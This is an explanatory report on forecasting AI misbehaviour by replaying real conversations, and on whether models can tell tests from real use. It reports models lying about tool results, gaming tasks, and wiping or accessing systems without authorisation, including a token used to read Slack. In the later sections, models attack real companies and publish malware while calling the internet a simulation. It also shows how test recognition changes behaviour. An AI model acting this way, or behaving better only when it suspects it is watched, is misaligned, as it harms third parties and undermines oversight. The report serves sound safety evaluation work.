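Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps. They first draw a random sample of user messages from recent use of the old model. They cut off each conversation right after the sampled message and call what remains a prefix.

Next, the new model answers each prefix in a setting as close as possible to the real product. The earlier messages, including the old model's responses, stay unchanged. An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list.

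In the fourth step, the researchers add any discoveries to the list, fix the instructions for a model judge that detects each behaviour, and calculate the forecast. If X is the new model, Y the old one and c a behaviour, the forecast is

r_c(X → Y) = (answers by X that show c) / (prefixes from Y that X answered).

For example, if 40 of 200,000 answers misstate what a tool returned, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. Finally, after the release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

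Using the same judge makes the comparison fair, but both rates then include the judge's mistakes. Suppose a behaviour really occurs twice in 100,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one clean response in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 12 per 100,000 both before and after release, so the forecast will look excellent even though about 10 of those 12 flags are false.

The simulation also covers only one response per conversation, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

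### How OpenAI tested it

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the forecasts cover the three later releases.

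The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, and produced those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They first registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the model came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, which are the ones they report. They first looked at the outcomes the next day.

They compared the method with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. A score on hard prompts isn't a rate in ordinary use, so the researchers converted it by fitting a line for each category,

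log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and q its rate in production. They had only three earlier models to fit each line to, so these estimates were always going to be rough. The other alternative was simply to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

### Predicting the direction of change

A developer about to release a model mainly needs to know which problems will get worse. Across the three releases and nine content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while the hard prompts did so in 7.

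Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. No model failed any of the hard prompts in this category, so they showed no change at any of the three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted each result as wrong. Failing to register change in this way is a real weakness of a fixed test. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only blind forecast, both methods were right in 7 of 9 cases.

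The researchers also wanted to predict the rates themselves. They measured the error as a factor,

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast),

so that forecasting 20 or 5 when the truth is 10 counts as an error of 2 either way. The median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI. Here are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
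|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the most impressive, because the rate tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. A developer who saw this forecast before release could have tried to fix the behavior.

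Over all 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knew that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would also get a high correlation.

### Why it didn't beat assuming no change

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast p against the observed rate q with

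score = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

This average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The forecast was off by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking and only 2.5 for fabricated facts, but fabricated facts worsened the total score nearly twice as much because they are about nine times as common. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would be ahead on average across the remaining 19 behaviours, but it would be much further behind if its accurate forecast for lying about tools were excluded instead.

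The team had also registered the wrong old rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7. This made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and the p-value was 0.20. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, although this hurt their result. Against the hard prompts, the simulation's corrected p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they also corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes.

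They point out that the simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

But a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, so it is more useful to know how far to trust the simulation when it predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of them were closer to the outcome than the old rate was. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers should investigate a predicted increase and shouldn't be reassured by a predicted drop. Assuming that rates will stay the same would give them no warning at all.

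### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own use. This gives

forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

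The first bracket compares two simulations that differ only in their prefixes, so it measures the effect of outdated conversations. The second compares a simulation with real use by the same model in its own conversations, so it measures the effect of an imperfect environment. The two effects can cancel out. If outdated conversations doubled a rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right, but only by luck.

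With a perfect environment, the forecast for any behaviour would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment alone must have caused at least an eightfold error.

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This can happen only when the model calls that tool, so a small difference in how the simulation offers the tool could nearly eliminate the behavior. Hate speech needs only text and is probably less sensitive to such differences. Williams and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suspect the main problem was that they generated responses with different software from what serves real users. They have since changed this.

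This is fairly encouraging, because a developer can repair an environment but can't know what users will do next month. The choice of conversations still matters, though, because the researchers found that a behaviour's rate often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. They had drawn prefixes from a long period to get wider coverage, and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

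### How rare a failure it can find

Finding no cases of a behaviour doesn't show that it never happens. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the figure for 100,000 samples, which is about 0.003%.

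| Responses with no cases | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Noticing an unfamiliar behaviour is harder than counting a known one. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misconduct in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that the auditor would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, a limit nearly seven times higher than 3/n. The only evidence for the auditor's sensitivity is that, run in retrospect, it would have found calculator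 hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

Forecasts might improve if developers sampled risky conversations more heavily and corrected for this afterwards. Suppose that 1% of requests involve deleting files, and that a model deletes the wrong file only during those requests. If a developer replays 100,000 deletion requests and finds no wrong deletions, the highest plausible rate is 3 in 100,000 deletion requests, or about 1 in 3.3 million of all requests. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach but haven't tried it. It also requires knowing which conversations are risky, and a new model with new tools may fail in kinds of conversations where the old one never did.

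### Simulating tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because their responses depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the very harm that the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has a language model invent the tool responses, as other tool simulators do, but gives it four aids:

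| Aid | What it provides |
|---|---|
| The original session | The real response when the new model repeats a call, a guide for similar calls, and a record of temporary failures |
| The matching code | A copy of the project as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands and return the actual results |
| Past tool responses | Examples from other sessions of what a tool normally returns |
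| Read-only services | A way to look up what a network request would probably have returned |

The copy of the code avoids much of the trouble language models have keeping track of stored data. If the agent edits a file and then runs a test, the simulator can run the test on the edited file instead of guessing the result.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and asked it which of two endings, shown in random order, was real and which was simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is about the same as guessing. Each aid they tested also helped on its own.

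The simulator and the judge had been improved against each other over eight rounds, so the result may not hold for other judges. Later simulations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, reached 42% and 42.6%. A more direct check compares the rates of misconduct in simulation and in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the two roughly matched, though OpenAI describes the match as "just about, within error bars".

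OpenAI used only sessions for which it had the full state of the code, and these may be simpler than the rest. The original session is also least useful when the new model does something the old one didn't, because the simulator then has to make up more of what happens. This makes it harder to forecast new kinds of misconduct, which will usually take the agent off the recorded path.

### A version with public conversations

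Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

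WildChat did surprisingly well for such old data. Replaying its conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although they took place years before the behaviour existed. The fault was in the model, and ordinary questions were enough to reveal it.

Sheahan and Carroll report that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. WildChat probably did worse on these behaviours because most of its chats are short. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

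OpenAI's judge uses a model's private reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read that reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error on misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the judge. That difference could be due to chance, but Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

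An advantage of public conversations is that anyone can use them to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four labs on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Anthropic's auditing agent Petri, the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misconduct or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults.

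### Use in later releases

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had it answer conversations from GPT-5.4. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation software then changed so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. This is a serious weakness, because the method's main attraction is that people can check its forecasts. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old version of the software until it has compared the forecasts with the results.

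For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI stopped relying on the simulated rate alone. It ran the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes and reported the difference. If the environment makes a behaviour look half as common for both models as it really is, the ratio between them is still right. The comparison doesn't help if the environment affects one model more than the other.

The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI decided that the increase didn't materially change the model's risk. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing many behaviours. Testing ten unchanged behaviours this way would give about one false alarm on average.

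The coding simulation's more serious prediction was that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others and wiped those without asking. The match between the simulation and real use is probably the best evidence that the method works for agents, although OpenAI doesn't give figures that would let readers compare the two increases.

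OpenAI called the absolute rate, about a quarter of a percent, low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects that this is a share of real coding tasks by OpenAI employees. It amounts to one task in 400, or about one a month for someone who gives an agent 20 tasks each working day.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misconduct and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. With counts this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Searching for credentials, however, became more common. In one flagged session, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

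GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.135% in this simulation, little more than half its July rate. OpenAI had changed the tasks and the categories of misconduct, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model improved. Comparing two models in the same simulation is therefore much more reliable than comparing rates from different simulations.

The judge flagged neither model at the highest level of severity, which covers misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. By the 3/n rule, such behaviour could still occur in up to 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the judge never misses a case. At that rate, there would be about 55 cases a day on a service that handled a million similar tasks daily.

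Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, although The Decoder wrote of the June results that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested". Leaving out every task in which either model showed such signs gave a reduction of about 57%, so suspicion that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement.

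OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) uses the simulation as part of its case that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. The simulation is reasonable evidence for everyday coding, but replayed tasks provide little evidence about situations that rarely come up in them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a situation that very few employees' coding sessions would include. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs.

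### What this means for email and document agents

The conversations behind the June forecasts exclude most of the work that office agents do. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, Codex, employees' chats and Temporary Chats. They also excluded every conversation with an attached file, because their software couldn't process attachments.

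A company's email agent would probably run through the programming interface or a business account, and people often give a document agent its work as an attached file. The error of 1.5 may therefore not hold for either. The 20 behaviours are also mostly faults in what a model says, and none involves sending an email to the wrong person or changing a shared document without permission. The coding simulations cover unauthorised actions by the model, but only when OpenAI's own staff are using it, and OpenAI treats them as evidence about internal risk more than about customers.

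The simulator's aids would also need to change. Suppose a developer wants to replay last week's request to move the client meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Read-only access to the calendar would show the meeting already on Thursday, because the old agent moved it. The new agent might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to do, in which case the developer would not learn how it handles the request.

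A copy of the mailbox, calendar and documents as they were when the user made the request would serve the same purpose as the matching code. Williams and colleagues mention that the idea could work for files other than code. A developer could load the copy into a rebuilt application, let the new agent work there, and check the database for changes the user hadn't authorised.

These copies would contain a lot of private correspondence, including messages from people who never agreed to have them kept, so many companies could probably save them only for their own staff or for customers who opt in. Those samples would be small, and even if 20,000 replayed requests produced no misdirected emails, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 6,700.

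## Whether models can tell tests from real use

Replaying real conversations works partly because they give the model few signs that it is being tested. Most other tests of conduct are much easier to recognise, and a model that recognises one may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Models can also mistake real use for a test, as in 2026, when several attacked real computer systems while treating them as part of an exercise.

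### How recognition distorts a test

Suppose an office agent forwards confidential files in 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of tests, it forwards files in 0.02% of them. If it also mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it forwards files in 1.9% of real tasks, which is 95 times the rate in tests. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would recognise nearly all of those too.

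Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. An agent that thinks a mailbox is fake may see no harm in emptying it, even if it would not empty a real one. A developer who knows only that a model suspected it was being tested can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

The reason a model suspects a test also matters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. In an office test, a mailbox where every message is perfectly spelled would be a clue in the environment, while a request to hide a payment from investors would be a clue in the task, however realistic the mailbox was.

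Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that clues in the task do little harm if the same tasks are equally common in real use, because the model would be just as likely to take them for tests there. This is a good argument for testing on a representative sample of real tasks, but it doesn't apply to tests for blackmail or sabotage, which use situations that agents rarely face in real use.

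### Four ways to measure recognition

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated suspicion | Search the model's reasoning and messages for remarks about a test | A model can suspect a test without mentioning it |
| Questions afterwards | Show a model the finished transcript and ask whether it was a test | Models confidently label some real work as tests |
| Realism win rate | Show a judge a test transcript beside a real one and ask which is real | The result depends on the judge and on the real transcripts |
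| Internal signals | Find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates tests from real use | The pattern may reflect something else, such as writing style |

The easiest thing to measure is how often a model says it may be in a test, but this can be misleading. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 said so in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when Souly and colleagues asked the models to pick out the tests, Opus 4.5 did slightly better, by two or three percentage points in some comparisons. A developer who read only the models' reasoning would have thought the newer Opus 4.5 was worse at recognising tests.

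The testing software can also hide a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Petri, Anthropic's published auditing agent, can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again when the model mentions a test. The final version may then contain no suspicion, even if the model voiced it several times in earlier versions. Souly and colleagues therefore report suspicion in the final version, in any version, and on average.

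Researchers can ask a model after a session whether it was a test, rather than rely on the model to say so unprompted. But *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes highly confident that real coding sessions were tests. Its ratings also clustered at a few values, so they were little use for detecting small improvements in realism.

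Kissane and colleagues prefer the realism win rate, which builds on a comparison method from AISI:

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the test for the real transcript) / (all pairs).

The judge must choose which transcript in each pair is the test, so a judge that cannot tell tests from real use should score about 50%. The forced choice also means that a judge that tends to label everything a test can't give both transcripts that label. The researchers also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but the judge could pick it out for irrelevant reasons, such as its length.

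Measuring a model's internal activity seems a more direct way to find out whether it can tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research, each with one that resembled real use and one that resembled a test. They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two prompts across all pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the activity pointed along it. At each model's best layer, a real prompt scored as more real than a test prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

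This signal hardly predicted whether a model would voice suspicion about a particular prompt. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of suspicion, and across all layers the correlation between the signal and the models' statements stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction would give. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity towards the "test" end, models mentioned tests more often, so the signal does have something to do with testing. The real prompts came from public chats and the test prompts from an honesty benchmark, so some of the signal may come from differences in subject or style.

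### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2. First, they showed finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. Second, they searched the model's original reasoning for remarks about an alignment test (a test of conduct). Third, they searched it for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work.

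| Transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
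| OpenAI's private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

In every group of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. The choice of measure matters, however. The model identified all of the reward hacking tests when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them.

The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was mostly trying out the model or asking for help with a school assignment. A designer can easily rename a file, but a model might still have other clues after the obvious ones are removed.

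The close match between real and replayed conversations is encouraging but unsurprising, because everything in a replayed conversation except the last response is real. A replay of an agent's work is harder to disguise. For example, GPT-6 Astra suspected that OpenAI's coding simulation was not real.

### Putting real materials into coding tests

Kissane and colleagues tried to make Petri's tests harder to recognise. Petri plays the user and writes the tool responses while another model works on the task. By default, Petri also invents that model's standing instructions, its tools and the code it works on.

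The researchers used five scenarios in which a user asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests. One test contained an impossible requirement, so the model could pass only by cheating. They ran each scenario ten times and had Sonnet 4.5 compare the 50 transcripts with real Claude Code sessions.

The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% with material Petri generated itself to 32.8% when Petri could select from a library of real instructions, tool definitions and codebases. Even with the library, the judge identified the test in about two-thirds of pairs.

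An analysis of one scenario suggests that real materials helped by making the judge much less likely to reject a transcript as "too clean" and less likely to flag unrealistic users or artificial pressure. The judge flagged inconsistent tool responses slightly more often, probably because Petri has more to keep track of in a real codebase. Software that stores the state is therefore still needed, even with real materials.

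Real examples of users' messages were much less useful. In a separate experiment on chat tests, the researchers gave Petri a file of genuine messages to draw on, but this barely made its own messages more convincing. For an office agent, a realistic calendar won't help much if the request to move the meeting reads as though a model wrote it.

The greater realism made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more often in the more realistic tests, but the result was very uncertain. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is 99% sure that nobody is testing it. Since the judge could usually still spot the tests, the experiment can't rule that out.

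### Small and narrow comparison sets

The 25 real coding sessions all came from Kissane's own use of Claude Code, and the researchers reused them for all 50 tests. Any peculiarity in how one person works with one coding tool could therefore affect every score. With 25 sessions, each comparison is worth four percentage points of a single test transcript's score.

These sessions were also more ordinary than a typical Petri test, so the judge could do well with a simple rule, such as choosing the more harmful or dramatic transcript as the test. To make such rules less effective, the researchers assembled a second set of 30 transcripts, containing ten coding sessions, ten chats with harmful requests, and ten chats with people in unusual or vulnerable situations.

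But two-thirds of that set is chats, which look quite different from an agent's work. A developer testing an email agent would need real email sessions from many users, including some that look suspicious. These may be hard to collect for the same privacy reasons that make realistic mailboxes scarce.

Win rates from different studies aren't comparable. The judge in OpenAI's coding simulation compared two endings to the same real session, while Kissane and colleagues' judge compared whole transcripts of different tasks. Judges also vary in skill. In one check, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in how well they detected the same tests.

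### When the task gives the test away

Kissane and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a shutdown scenario. The agent works through small coding jobs until it receives an alert that a new model will replace it. The agent has the access it needs to edit the script that will shut it down.

| Version of the scenario | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original, with real materials | Near 0% |
| Rewritten in more realistic detail | 15.0% |
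| Rewritten, with real materials | 19.3% |

Rewriting the task helped more than improving the environment, but the judge still identified the test about four times in five. The main clue is the situation, which few real users put a coding agent in, so even a perfect copy of a real computer would not remove it.

A win rate of 50% may be too high a target for a simulated transcript of an alarming situation. When the researchers compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. If a real transcript of an alarming situation would win only 20% of its comparisons, a simulated one that wins 19.3% is about as realistic as it can be. Measuring the real win rate would require real transcripts of attempted shutdowns, which hardly exist.

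AISI's experiment separates the two causes more clearly. Souly and colleagues used the requests Claude Code sends to rebuild its tools and the way it handles long histories. They then ran tasks from their own staff's Claude Code sessions in the rebuilt version. With ordinary tasks in both sets, the best model identified the test in 62% of pairs, and most models did worse than guessing.

The same software was less convincing when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models compared rated these tests as more test-like than real sessions. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models in their main study, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught.

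### Models that treated real systems as simulated

The clearest examples of the opposite error come from cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July. Anthropic began looking for them after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

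Anthropic's prompts wrongly said that the models had no internet access. The company reported a fourth case in September:

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
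| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided that the internet was a complete replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information | Assumed that the system belonged to the exercise |

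Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it treated as proof that the environment was staged. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information. By September, it no longer accepted the models' account of what they believed. It had shown the evidence from Mythos 5's session to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

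Anthropic also paused the session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility up to 88% of the time soon after deciding to publish the software, but almost never by the time it published. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Even when a model correctly says that it is in a simulation, the statement may partly be an excuse for what it does next. Stated suspicion is therefore a weaker measure of whether the model has recognized a test.

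### Does recognition change what models do?

Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test made it more likely to blackmail, which is evidence that models can behave better when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2's reasoning about tests or grading was more likely to influence its decisions in traditional alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

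By contrast, Anthropic's newest results come from simulated versions of the cybersecurity exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run by the two newer models, the model had expressed the belief that the environment was a simulation. The results therefore can't show what these models would do if they thought the systems were real.

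Anthropic tested whether such beliefs cause harmful actions by editing the evidence in the original incidents and letting the models continue. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. It stopped publishing by that route only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

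Permission mattered more to Opus 4.7 than reality did:

| Evidence added to the session | Runs in which Opus 4.7 kept accessing the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23% |
| An explicit instruction not to access it | 0% |

These experiments began in the middle of sessions that had already gone wrong, and another model simulated the later tool responses, so the results don't show how often models would attack real companies. But they suggest that making a test more realistic won't always change how a model behaves, particularly if the model thinks somebody has authorised the action.

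Anthropic found no single cause for models' habit of assuming they are in a simulation, but notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so models may default to that assumption when unsure. In some computer-use tasks where a fault had removed the intended solution, Mythos 5 reset other people's passwords or guessed its way past a login. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway".

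Such behaviour appeared in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. It still matters when agents are trained in copies of email and calendar applications, because an agent that is never penalised for careless messages to simulated clients may learn to be careless whenever an inbox looks simulated.

### Tests that used the live internet on purpose

A model's false belief that it is in a simulation doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

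Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports less severe behaviour on real websites. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to say that it might have information about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

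The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. But a person who receives a form cannot know that the sender is taking a test. Even on public pages, an agent that is allowed to submit forms needs a copy of the site or a filter that stops it before it acts.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and in October it published an update on other security changes to its evaluations.

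### What to tell a model about a test

A developer measuring a model's ability can usually tell the model that it is being tested, as long as it still does its best. In a test of conduct, this would defeat the purpose, because the developer would learn only how the model behaves when it knows it is being watched or thinks its actions have no consequences.

Making tests more realistic has a drawback, because a model that can't distinguish them from real use may mistake real use for a test. Suppose 99% of the systems an agent has encountered were simulated, and it now sees a clue that is ten times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real are 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. The agent would be right to think it is probably in a simulation, but a 9% chance of deleting somebody's real files is still far too high.

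The safest approach is to give the agent rules that hold in both tests and real use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think the internet it has found is fake.

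The same advice applies to office tests. The instructions can forbid the agent to email anyone outside the company, but they shouldn't reveal that no email leaves the system. If the agent knows a careless message can't hurt anyone, the test no longer measures whether it is careful with real clients.

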